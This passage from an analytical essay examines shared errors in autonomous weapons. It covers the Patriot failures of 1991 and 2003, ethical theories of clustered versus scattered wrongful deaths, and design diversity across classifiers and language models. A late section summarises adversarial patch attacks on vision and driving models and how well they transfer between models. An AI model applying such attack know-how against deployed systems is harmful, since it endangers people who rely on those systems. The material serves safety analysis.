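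Shared errors can sometimes reduce the number of victims. Suppose ten drones, each with a 1% error rate, examine the same 1,000 civilian vans one after another, and any drone can attack by itself. If their errors are independent, each van has a 9.6% chance that at least one drone will wrongly attack it, so the drones will hit about 96 vans. If the drones are copies that always agree about a given van, they all misidentify the same ten vans and the other 990 are safe. The owners of those ten bear all the risk, because every drone would attack their vans.

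If each drone misidentifies one van in 100 and a second drone must confirm each target, two independent drones would wrongly agree on one van in 10,000. Two copies of the same drone would still wrongly agree on one in 100, because they make the same mistakes. In 2003, Patriot operators treated a second battery's report as confirmation, though both reports may have had the same cause.

### The clock error at Dhahran

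On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery guarding the air base there did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US government's audit office, traces the failure to a rounding error.

After a Patriot radar detected a possible Scud, the software predicted where the missile would be next and processed only signals from that area, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the time, which the computer counted in tenths of a second from when it was switched on. It converted this count to seconds using only 24 binary digits. A tenth has no exact binary form, just as a third has no exact decimal form, so the error grew the longer the computer ran. After eight hours the clock was wrong by 0.0275 seconds, which shifted the range gate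 by about 55 metres. By about 20 hours a Scud would be outside the range gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and its range gate was off by about 687 metres.

Patriots in Israel had the same error. Whether it caused a failure depended on how long a battery had run since its last restart, which varied from crew to crew. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Six batteries protected the airfields and seaports of Dhahran, and GAO attributes the failure to only one. If all six had run that long without a restart, the whole defence could have failed at once.

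Unlike the misidentifications that critics fear most, the Dhahran failure involved missing a real target, and it killed the deployer's own soldiers. Engineers could also find the cause in the code, which is much harder with a trained classifier. But the failure shows how tests can miss a shared flaw. The Army had designed Patriot to operate for a few hours in one place against Soviet aircraft, and had never used it against Scuds before the Gulf War.

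### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down the Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. These were two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army psychologist who had worked on the system for decades. In another friendly-fire incident, an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft, according to Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing*.

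The software played a part in both shootdowns. In the Tornado's case, the computer's criteria for identifying a missile that homes in on radar covered the many types available worldwide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British summary of the inquiry. The inquiry thought engineers should have based the criteria much more closely on Iraq's known missiles. Other batteries presumably used criteria this general too, which casts doubt on Ruzic's statement that the faulty identification was confined to one battery. A reporter with another unit also described computers labelling friendly aircraft as ballistic missiles and showing missiles that did not exist, according to *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004). The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* records that Patriots also fired at false targets in 1991.

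Broad criteria alone were not enough to bring an aircraft down, however, or Patriots would have shot down many more. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 60 Patriot units and 41,000 coalition flights, and estimated that the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the battery's signal and identified the aircraft as friendly, had probably lost power without warning the crew. The British inquiry concluded that a reply would have prevented the engagement. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification signal, perhaps because its communications equipment had not arrived. The software flaw was probably shared, but the other failures were specific to one aircraft and one battery.

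American investigators blamed the transponder for the misidentification and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed the transponder among several contributory factors, along with the criteria and the crew's training. Both can be right, because the accident would not have happened without all of these factors.

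Accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown disagree about what the software got wrong. Hawley says interference created a false ballistic missile track. The interceptor, which carries its own radar seeker, searched for the missile and found the jet. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), based on a military summary, reports that two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile. Their agreement made the operators "increasingly confident", though the summary did not explain the error. If interference or common software misled both batteries, the second report added little evidence. By the table above, it might have been wrong 11% of the time instead of 1%, or nearly always.

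Trust in the computer was also widespread among operators, because the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, far longer than the ten seconds in ARI's account, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. Scharre relies on differences between people to prevent mass failure, but an army removes much of that variety when it teaches every crew not to question the computer.

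ARI and Hawley both report that an order to ready the launchers set off an automatic engagement in the second accident. If so, the standby rule introduced after the Tornado's loss contributed to the accident, and it would have created the same risk for every unit that followed it with its computer in automatic mode. The Washington Post reports instead that the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

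Ding treats the three 2003 incidents as one case, assuming they all stem from how contractors developed Patriot's software. That assumption is reasonable for the system's design and automatic mode, but it cannot explain why these batteries failed when others did not. Batteries across the fleet shared weaknesses in software, training and procedure, and the accidents happened where local failures or interference exposed them. The accidents support Scharre's claim that flaws repeat across a fleet, but they do not show that the whole fleet will fail at the same moment.

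### Repairing every copy at once

One advantage of a shared flaw is that a single correction can remove it from every copy of the software. To change how its soldiers judge vehicles, an army has to train thousands of people, and some will forget the training.

The benefit can be large if the flaw causes errors often. The fleet that makes about 109 errors on one day in eleven would make about 1,100 over 110 days. If its developers find the cause on the first bad day and take 15 days to correct every drone, the fleet will probably have one or two more bad days and make about 260 errors in all. Errors with unrelated causes would still add up to about 1,100, because correcting the cause of one would not prevent the others.

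Fixing the flaw helps much less in the fleet that fails completely on one day in 1,000. The flaw has already caused 1,000 errors by the time the developers know about it, and the next bad day might have been years away even without a repair. An enemy who has found the flaw can also choose when the first bad day comes.

The figure of 15 days comes from Dhahran. The Army received Israeli data showing the growing error on 11 February 1991 and released corrected software on 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the Scud struck. Officials blamed the delay on the time needed to arrange wartime transport. On 21 February they had warned users that "very long run times" could cause trouble, without saying how long was too long. According to Ding, specialists had not prioritized the correction because they doubted that anyone would run the system for so long. The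 Israelis had found the error by recording their systems' performance, but American commanders had not used their recorders because they feared shutting Patriots down.

Even a quick fix may not reach every machine right away. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update within hours, but technicians had to restart many of the crashed computers by hand. Weapons in the field may be out of radio contact when a correction is ready, and Patriot crews in 1991 had to shut their systems down for an hour or two to install each change. With a trained classifier, developers must also check that retraining has not introduced new errors, and an army under attack may not want to wait for those checks.

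A shared flaw can go unfixed even when people know about it. The Defense Science Board said that the main encrypted system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many exercises before 2003, and was puzzled that this had never led to a thorough repair. Hawley reports that the Army later improved oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer, but that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, partly because training remained too short.

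Commanders can also stop a whole fleet while they look for the cause. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Patriots fired no more missiles in that war and so hit no more friendly aircraft. But ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get approval, so the order also removed most of the protection Patriots were meant to provide. According to Hawley, it was lucky that Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriots needed to stop.

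## Whether clustered wrongful deaths are worse than scattered ones

The easiest way to judge whether it matters morally that a shared flaw bunches wrongful deaths together is to consider a single choice. Suppose an army must choose between two types of drone for a war zone where 100,000 civilians live. The scattered type will wrongly kill ten civilians over the war, one at a time. Drones of the clustered type all share a flaw. There is a 99% chance that nothing will trigger it and they will wrongly kill nobody, and a 1% chance that something will and they will wrongly kill a thousand civilians in a day.

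The expected toll is ten for both types, so someone who judges weapons only by expected deaths has no reason to prefer either. Many people do have a preference, but the theories that might justify one support different choices.

### Aversion to catastrophe

Economists call a preference for scattered deaths over clustered ones catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define it as preferring the less spread-out of two distributions of the number of deaths that have the same average. One way to express it is to give d deaths a badness of d^γ, where γ is a number the evaluator chooses. If γ is 1, every death adds the same amount of badness. If γ is higher, each death adds more than the one before, and if it is lower, each adds less.

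| γ | Badness of ten certain deaths | Badness of a 1% chance of a thousand | Worse type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 6.9 | 3.3 | Scattered |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| 1.2 | 15.8 | 39.8 | Clustered |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | Clustered |

The formula expresses a preference but gives no reason for it. Rheinberger estimated the value of 0.84 from an experiment in which people chose between road safety policies, so they leaned slightly against catastrophe aversion. This seems to be the usual finding. Of the 19 survey results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 show people accepting catastrophe risk, three show them averse to it and three are mixed. In one survey of 222 people, 20% thought 25 to 30 deaths in a single London Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

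These answers are weak evidence of what is right, because the questions are hypothetical and their wording can reverse the result. In a problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, 72% chose the certain outcome when the options were described in terms of lives saved, but 78% chose the gamble when the same options were described in terms of deaths. The subject matters too, since a study of nuclear accidents found catastrophe aversion. People might react to a fleet of armed drones more as they do to a reactor than to a road.

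Participants in one of Rheinberger's experiments said they would hold the planner accountable for many small accidents but regarded a rare large one as a random event. If this explains the results, they may not apply to weapons. An army that chose the clustered drones would have knowingly accepted a 1% chance of killing a thousand people, so bad luck would be a poor excuse.

Some regulators build catastrophe aversion into their rules by limiting how often accidents of each size may happen. If the rule allows ten single deaths per war and treats all deaths alike, it also allows a 1% chance per war of a thousand deaths in a day. If the tolerable frequency instead falls with the square of the number killed, that chance must be no more than one in 100,000. A weapons reviewer could adopt such a rule, but Rheinberger and Treich object that such standards lack a good theoretical foundation.

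The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a reason for greater aversion to clustered deaths. He would give a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths priority over the certain loss of 200 people, because losing about two-thirds of the American population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. This reason depends on what so large a loss does to the surviving society, so it does not show that a thousand deaths in one event are worse than ten deaths in each of a hundred events when the wider consequences are the same.

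### Equal risks and Keeney's conflict

Another concern is whether people bear equal risks beforehand. If anyone in the war zone could be a victim, each civilian has a one in 10,000 chance of dying by mistake with either type of drone, so neither is fairer. If the shared flaw could cause mistakes only in one town of a thousand people, each of them would have a one in 100 chance and everyone else would have none. But the scattered type could be just as unfair if it made mistakes only in that town. *Equity in Social Risk* found that people also consider who gains from a risk when they judge its fairness, and here much of the gain may go to the army's own soldiers.

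Equal risk and the avoidance of catastrophe can conflict. Ralph Keeney proved this in 1980, in *Equity and Public Risk*, and a case with two people shows why. Two villagers have independent chances p and q of being killed by mistake. Let v₀, v₁ and v₂ be the value of the outcomes in which nobody, one villager or both die. The expected value is

v₀ + (p + q)(v₁ − v₀) + pq(v₂ − 2v₁ + v₀)

Shifting risk from one villager to the other leaves p + q unchanged, but pq grows as the risks become more equal. If one villager has a 20% risk and the other none, they cannot both die. If each has a 10% risk, there is a 1% chance that both will. Anyone who prefers the equal split and judges outcomes only by the number of deaths must therefore think v₂ − 2v₁ + v₀ is positive, meaning the second death is a smaller loss than the first. Someone averse to catastrophe thinks the second death is a larger loss,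 and so must prefer to put the whole risk on one villager.

Commanders face a version of this conflict when they confine a weapon to a small area. If the clustered drones can fly only over a town of 500 people, they cannot kill more than 500. But if the expected toll stays at ten, each resident has a one in 50 chance of dying, 200 times the risk each civilian would bear if the danger were spread across the whole zone. Limiting where a weapon operates, as is usually advised, avoids this unfairness only if it also lowers the expected toll, for instance because the area has fewer civilians.

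Keeney assumed that one person's death does not make another's more likely. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* points out that this assumption limits the relevance of his result to real catastrophes, and extends the result to linked risks. The limitation matters a great deal for identical drones, because they can share a flaw. Suppose each of the two villagers has a 10% risk of being killed. If a shared flaw would kill both or neither, there is a 10% chance that both die. If the errors are independent, the chance is 1%, although each villager's own risk is the same. An army that could make its drones fail independently, at the same error rate, would therefore reduce the chance of a catastrophe without treating anybody less fairly.

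### How people fare afterwards

Both villagers may have had the same chance of being killed, yet one is dead and the other alive. Someone who dislikes such inequality could give extra weight to the people who end up worst off. This does not settle the choice between the two types of drone, because under the usual formula each death counts the same however many other people die.

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, instead asks, for each possible outcome, what level of well-being would be equally good if everybody had it, and then averages those levels, weighted by probability. He applies this method to a hazard that gives each of two people a 50% chance of dying. Although the expected number of deaths is one in every case, he finds the hazard worst if exactly one of them is sure to die, less bad if their risks are independent, and least bad if either both die or neither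 does.

By this method the clustered drones can be the better choice. If a survivor's well-being counts as 1 and a dead person's as 0, and a square root expresses the aversion to inequality, then d deaths among n people give an equivalent level of (1 − d/n)². Suppose the drones threaten only an isolated town of a thousand people. The scattered type is sure to kill ten of them, which gives 0.99², or 0.9801. The clustered type has a 99% chance of killing no one, which gives 1, and a 1% chance of killing everyone, which gives 0, so its expected level is 0.99. The loss is 0.0199 with the scattered type, about twice the 0.01 with the clustered type.

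If we count all 100,000 people in the war zone instead, the losses differ by only about half of one per cent. The preference for clustering is strong when a disaster would kill nearly everyone counted, because few people would survive to be better off than the victims. Fleurbaey concedes that his method makes it hard to evaluate part of a population separately. An army could therefore make the preference strong or almost eliminate it by choosing whom to count.

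Fleurbaey finds it especially intuitive that a hazard certain to kill somebody is less acceptable than one that may kill nobody. He admits that it is less intuitive to prefer a hazard that will kill either everybody or nobody to independent risks, but he attributes the resistance to an illusion. In his view, people want to avoid a catastrophe mainly because it might endanger later generations, which can be counted separately. This plausibly explains Sunstein's case. But a thousand deaths in a war zone do not threaten the existence of later generations, and someone may be appalled by them without being confused.

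### What each civilian could object to

Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon hold that an act is right if one can justify it to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. They compare individual objections and resist adding up many small ones to outweigh a large one. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the dilemma this creates for risky acts. Most public policy becomes hard to justify if people may object because of what actually happens to them, but if they may object only to their prospects beforehand, contractualism may lead to much the same conclusions as cost-benefit analysis.

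Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends a version of contractualism that judges acts by each person's prospects. Ossenkopp (2026), in *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them*, illustrates this kind of view with a disease that will make everyone in a place lose a finger. A vaccine would prevent this but carries a small independent risk of death for each person. If the risk is small enough, vaccination is in everyone's interest, and on this view it remains right however many inhabitants there are, even though with enough of them somebody will almost certainly die. The view also implies that no civilian in the war zone has a stronger objection to one type of drone than to the other, because the risk is one in 10,000 with both.

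Ossenkopp then changes the vaccine so that it kills everyone with a certain gene and saves everybody else. Exactly ten inhabitants have the gene, but nobody knows who they are. If the population is large enough, each person's risk is still tiny and the argument from prospects still favours vaccination. Many people find that implausible, particularly since the same theory would forbid vaccination if the ten were known. Ossenkopp attributes the difference to a conflict of interest between people that the theory leaves out, and offers a variant that accounts for the links between their fates.

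A flaw in a classifier can work like the gene. If the scattered drones kill ten people through separate chance errors, every civilian faces much the same risk. If every copy will mistake ten particular green lorries for army trucks, the drivers' interests conflict with everybody else's, even though nobody yet knows which lorries they are. The clustered type would raise the same problem if it killed the drivers of a thousand green lorries, so this objection depends more on how the flaw determines who dies than on how many people die in a day.

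The vaccine also benefits the people who bear its risk. The drones benefit civilians in the war zone only if soldiers would have put them in greater danger. If not, any justification for the risk to those civilians must rest on what other people gain.

Suikkanen proposes that contractualists consider both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. This gives only limited help in choosing between the drones, because the risks are the same and the clustered type will probably harm nobody. If it does kill a thousand people, a contractualist who compares objections one at a time has no obvious way to treat their deaths as worse than ten deaths.

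### Villages, escalation and the chance to stop

None of these theories gives a convincing reason to think that clustering in itself makes wrongful deaths worse. Much of the fear of a fleet-wide failure may come from its likely effects. One can test this by supposing that those effects are absent and asking whether scattered deaths still seem preferable.

A thousand deaths in one town may leave it without doctors, teachers or anyone to look after the orphans. Ten deaths spread across a country do not, so drones whose errors are clustered could cause harm beyond the deaths themselves. But this harm depends on where the victims live and how they are related. If the thousand victims came from 500 villages, all the villages might survive. Ten scattered killings could destroy a family if all the victims belonged to it.

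Deaths can even be less bad for the victims' relatives when they happen together. Rheinberger and Treich quote an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly and knows that one of four aircraft is defective. If they take separate aircraft, one of them will certainly die and the other three will mourn. If they fly together, there is a three-in-four chance that all of them will live, and each person's risk is the same either way. The American president and vice-president travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive. Whether it is better for people to share a fate therefore depends on whether the survivors would mainly grieve or mainly carry on the victims' work.

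Scattered deaths may give an army time to intervene. If the scattered drones would kill ten people without interference, but there is an even chance that the army notices a pattern after the fourth death and grounds them, the expected toll is seven. Nobody may have time to stop the clustered drones once the flaw appears. This is a strong practical reason to prefer the scattered type, but it works by lowering the expected number of deaths, which means the two types never had the same expected toll.

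Escalation could also add deaths. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the enemy would mistake a thousand deaths in a day for a deliberate massacre and retaliate, killing 20,000 people. Since such a day has a 1% chance of happening, retaliation would add 40 expected deaths to the clustered drones' original 10. These numbers are invented, but even a small chance of escalation could dominate the comparison. Ten separate mistakes would be less likely to provoke such a response, although anger could still build over a series of them.

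Scattered deaths also have a disadvantage, because people may not notice them, and if nobody notices a pattern, the same error can recur in the next war. The destruction of Flight 655 led to a detailed inquiry, while Khan's reporters found hundreds of deaths in Iraq and Syria that the military had not counted. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission observed that the public seemed to accept more harm from many small accidents than from rare severe ones.

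Suppose the army uses the drones in ten wars. The scattered errors will kill 100 people if the army never discovers them, but ten if it corrects them after the first war. The clustered errors will kill about 96 people on average, even if the army removes the flaw as soon as it appears, because the flaw will usually not appear in any of the ten wars and the army will have no chance to fix it. Clustered errors are therefore much worse than scattered errors that the army corrects, and only slightly better than scattered errors it never discovers.

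Each of these effects changes either the number of deaths or what happens to the survivors, and Heller could accept all of them. Someone who accounted for them and still preferred the scattered drones would have to rely on catastrophe aversion itself, and would have to accept more expected deaths, at least in some cases, to avoid a single day with many deaths.

### From job applications to killing

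Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who discuss algorithms that decide who gets a job or a loan, give a different kind of reason for thinking that repetition matters. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) lists their term "systemic exclusion" among several names for the situation in which the same people lose in many allocations.

Creel and Hellman begin with a single employer whose software rejects a qualified applicant for an arbitrary reason, such as an accidental pattern in its training data. They argue that this does not generally wrong her. An arbitrary rule serves the employer's aims badly, but employers do not owe it to applicants to pursue those aims well. Rejecting her because of her race would wrong her, but for a different reason.

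If most employers use the same software, or software trained on similar data, they may all reject the same applicant. Creel and Hellman think that shutting a person out of an important part of life requires a justification, and that an arbitrary rule cannot supply one. The wrong is the exclusion, and even a rule that serves the employers' aims might not justify it if the harm to the applicant is great enough.

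The first half of this argument does not carry over to weapons. One arbitrary rejection may wrong nobody, but killing a farmer because his lorry is green requires a justification even if it happens only once. The second half explains how something harmless becomes wrong through repetition, so it cannot explain why a mistaken killing becomes a worse wrong when other drones kill other people.

Repeated rejections also differ from repeated killings because they all fall on the same applicant, who suffers more with each one. When a thousand drones kill a thousand people, each victim is killed once. To extend the argument to these killings, one would have to treat a town or a people as the victim, which brings back the point about destroyed communities.

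The argument applies better to people who are still alive. A farmer whose lorry every drone would attack cannot make himself safer by choosing another road or waiting for another unit, much as the applicant cannot try another employer. If he knew, he might stop driving to market or to hospital, and even if he does not know, he is in danger wherever the drones fly. Like the complaint about errors that civilians cannot anticipate, this objection does not depend on how many people die. But it does not show that clustered deaths are worse than scattered ones, because a shared flaw can kill such farmers one at a time over a whole war.

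Creel and Hellman propose breaking the uniformity by choosing a model at random for each decision. Several models may perform about equally well but reject different qualified applicants, so with random choice nobody is shut out everywhere, and employers lose little or nothing.

For weapons, this remedy can increase the number of deaths. In the earlier example, ten drones each examine the same 1,000 civilian vans and attack without confirmation. If they all run copies of one model, they destroy only ten vans. Now suppose there are ten equally accurate models, each of which mistakes a different ten vans, and every drone picks a model at random for each van. A hundred vans are at risk, and each has a 10% chance of being attacked every time a drone examines it. After all ten drones have passed, each of those vans has a 65% chance of having been hit, so the drones destroy about 65.

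The results differ because an applicant needs only one employer to accept her, while a van's passengers need every drone not to strike them. Random choice gives the applicant more chances of success and the passengers more chances of being killed. It also spreads the danger over a hundred vans instead of ten. An army that valued this kind of fairness could choose it, but in this case about 55 more vans would be hit.

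## Whether mixing different models in a fleet reduces shared errors

Instead of choosing among several models at random, an army could put two different models in each weapon and let the weapon fire only if both label the object a target. Or it could give different weapons different models, so that a flaw in one model affects only part of the fleet. Engineers call both approaches design diversity, which means using systems built differently so that they are less likely to fail together.

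An agreement rule inside each weapon can reduce the number of civilians killed by mistake, which Heller would count in its favour. A mixed fleet does not change the average number of deaths, only how they cluster, so its value depends mostly on the effects of clustering, such as provoking the enemy or leaving no time to intervene.

### Two models that must agree

Suppose two models each wrongly label 1% of civilian vehicles as targets, and a weapon attacks only when both agree. On a road with 10,000 civilian vehicles, a weapon using one model would wrongly attack 100. If the two models' errors are independent, the pair would wrongly attack one. If one model fails in 30% of the cases where the other does, the pair would wrongly attack 30. That is still much safer than using a single model, but it kills thirty times as many people as someone who assumed independence would expect. An army can't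 tell from each model's accuracy alone how often both will be wrong about the same vehicle.

Requiring both models to agree also makes the weapon miss more targets. If each model recognises 90% of tanks and their misses are independent, both recognise only 81%. If one misses 40% of the tanks that the other misses, both recognise 84%. An army can recover the missed tanks by lowering both thresholds, but this also brings back some of the wrong attacks. A fair test therefore compares the pair with a single model whose threshold is high enough that it also recognises only 84% of tanks. The second model is worth adding only if the pair attacks fewer civilian vehicles than that single model.

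### Different models in different weapons

Suppose the earlier fleet, with a 1% error rate and a correlation of 0.1 between errors, consists of 1,000 weapons that make one engagement each. If the army divides the weapons equally among four models whose flaws are unrelated, each weapon's errors are correlated with those of 249 others instead of 999. The average number of errors stays at 10, but the spread around it falls by about half.

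| Fleet of 1,000 weapons | Average number of errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 10 | about 32 |
| Four models, unrelated flaws | 10 | about 16 |
| Four models, correlation of 0.05 between models | 10 | about 25 |
| A different model in every weapon, correlation of 0.05 | 10 | about 22 |

In the last two rows, the models share some of their weaknesses. Using four models then removes only about a fifth of the spread, and adding hundreds more hardly helps.

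If the fleet that fails completely on one day in 1,000 used four unrelated models instead of one, bad days would come about four times as often, but each would involve about 250 weapons instead of 1,000. An enemy looking for a flaw would be more likely to find one among four models, but could then exploit it in only a quarter of the fleet. These figures assume that each weapon examines different vehicles. If several pass over the same vans, a mixed fleet will hit more of them, as random choice did.

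### Twenty-seven programs for one anti-missile system

Long before engineers mixed trained classifiers, they hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, several people or teams write programs to the same specification, and the system acts on the majority's output. This can make the system very reliable if the programs fail independently. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using software whose task resembles target recognition. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs that read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly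 tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, more than one would have failed on about 126 tests. More than one failed on 1,255, and on two tests eight failed together. Programs written at different universities also failed together. One from Virginia and one from California both failed on 325 tests, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent. The Virginia program failed on 35% of the tests that the Californian one failed, close to the 30% supposed above.

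Several of the shared mistakes were understandable. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is not true once a computer rounds the numbers. Some programmers overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. Scharre relies on people making different mistakes, but these programmers made some of the same ones even though they worked alone and had hours to think.

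The experiment also showed a large gain from diversity, though it is often remembered as a defeat for it. An average program failed on about 700 of the million tests, while an average pair failed together on about 13. That is about 36 times as often as if their failures were independent, but about 54 times less often than a single program failed. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the field in *Modelling software design diversity* and similarly concluded that diversity can be expected to bring some increase in reliability, but that experts disagree about how much and that the increase is hard to measure for a particular system.

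Knight and Leveson recorded a failure if any of a program's 241 results was wrong, but only one of those results was the decision to launch. Two programs may therefore have agreed on a wrong launch less often than they failed together. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their finding might not hold for other problems and did not show that N-version programming was useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* defended it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce joint failures.

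### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already offered an explanation of why people who never meet write programs that fail together. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program picked at random, from all those that programmers might have written, fails on the input x. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the heart of the idea is that θ(x) generally differs from one input to another, because some inputs are harder to process correctly. Two separately written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

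P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that one civilian vehicle in 30 is hard to recognise, perhaps because it is half hidden or covered in snow, and that 30% of the models anyone might train would mistake it for a target. Suppose also that no model mistakes any of the other vehicles. Each model is then wrong about 1% of vehicles, and two models are both wrong about 0.3%, even if their developers shared nothing. The 30% in the first example could arise in this way.

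By the same reasoning, a majority vote can make an error more likely when most possible models would make it. If 60% of possible models would misidentify a certain van, a majority of three will misidentify it about 65% of the time. Requiring two models to agree before firing avoids this problem, because the chance that both misidentify the van is θ², which is never larger than θ.

### How alike trained models are

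Classifiers have more in common than separately written programs, since their developers often use the same public images and base models. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) provides the closest evidence to a weapon's task, from tests of object detectors in a driving simulator. One small detector, YOLOv8n, got about 19% of objects wrong, counting both missed objects and false detections. It shared roughly 80% of those errors with another YOLO model, but only about 40% with FCOS, a detector of a different design. The share of objects that both models got wrong was therefore about 8% for YOLOv8n and FCOS, compared with 16% for the two YOLO models.

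Giving one model a second viewpoint also helped. When the researchers ran the same detector on images from two cameras 30 centimetres apart, it got about 15% of objects wrong in both. Five cameras reduced this shared error to about 10%, and five different models reduced it to about 4%. A drone that circles for another look may gain some of the benefit of a second model. The tests covered one simulated town, with no camouflage or military vehicles.

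Models of different designs can still make many of the same errors. Geirhos and colleagues found an error consistency (κ) of 0.711 between two networks of quite different design. If two models with that κ each misidentified 10% of vehicles, both would misidentify the same 7.4% or so, and requiring them to agree would prevent only about a quarter of the errors either would make alone.

Researchers have measured agreement on a much larger scale for language models, because public leaderboards record their answers to the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another, compared with 33% and 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture made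 more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One pair of models from two companies gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An army that buys models from two suppliers may therefore unknowingly get two that make nearly the same errors.

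The 60% measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, while the 30% in the worked example measures how often one is wrong when the other is, so the two figures are not comparable. Whether it matters that the mistakes are the same depends on the weapon's firing rule. If one model labels a farmer's lorry "tank" and the other "missile launcher", a weapon that fires on any two military labels will attack the lorry, but one that requires matching labels will not.

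Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 language models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a version of κ that treats different wrong answers as disagreement. When they compared models of similar ability from different developers, the more capable models' mistakes overlapped more. Difficulty does not seem to explain the trend, because harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers. A preliminary analysis suggested that using a different architecture may not be enough to restore variety. The result on difficulty does not necessarily contradict Eckhardt and Lee, who count an input as hard if many models fail on it, whatever the reason. A question that looks easy to people could be hard in that sense because the models learned from the same misleading material.

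Leading language models may also make more similar errors than people do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. This supports Scharre's view of human variety better than anything in the record of targeting errors does, though forecasting is very different from recognising a lorry. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) presents cases in which three separately trained image-interpreting models gave the same confident wrong answer while ignoring the relevant part of the image. These are selected illustrations, so they do not show how common the problem is.

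### Attacks that carry over

Some adversarial inputs designed against one model also fool others. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested printed patterns on roadside advertisements against three driving models in a simulator. At a pedestrian crossing, the patterns succeeded 72 to 84% of the time against the model they were designed for and 58 to 72% of the time against the other two. Combining the models' predictions reduced the success rate by 8 to 15 percentage points but left it at 58 to 64%.

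Results for ordinary detectors conflict. In *AdvSerial* (2026), an attack designed for one YOLO detector succeeded 87% of the time against another, but attacks designed for YOLO detectors succeeded only 4 to 30% of the time against Faster R-CNN, which has a different design. Attacks designed for a third type of detector worked about 74% of the time on YOLO, while attacks designed for YOLO worked on that type 16 to 62% of the time. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that its attacks carried over strongly between YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN in both directions. How well two designs protect each other evidently depends on the attack, which the enemy chooses, so an army that measured 4% with one technique could not assume that the enemy would use it.

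If a weapon attacks only when two models agree on the target, an enemy has to fool both to make it attack a bus, but only one to hide a tank from it. Civilians therefore gain from the rule even where the deployer loses, and the deployer will be under pressure to drop it if its drones start overlooking tanks.

### What diversity costs

Each additional model needs its own development and testing. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that N independent versions of a program cost around N times as much as one, and that interest in the approach has revived because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Cheaper code doesn't help much with classifiers, whose main expense is labelled pictures. Buying one set of pictures for all the models would save money, but Bommasani and colleagues found in their fairness research that shared training data most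 reliably made models fail together.

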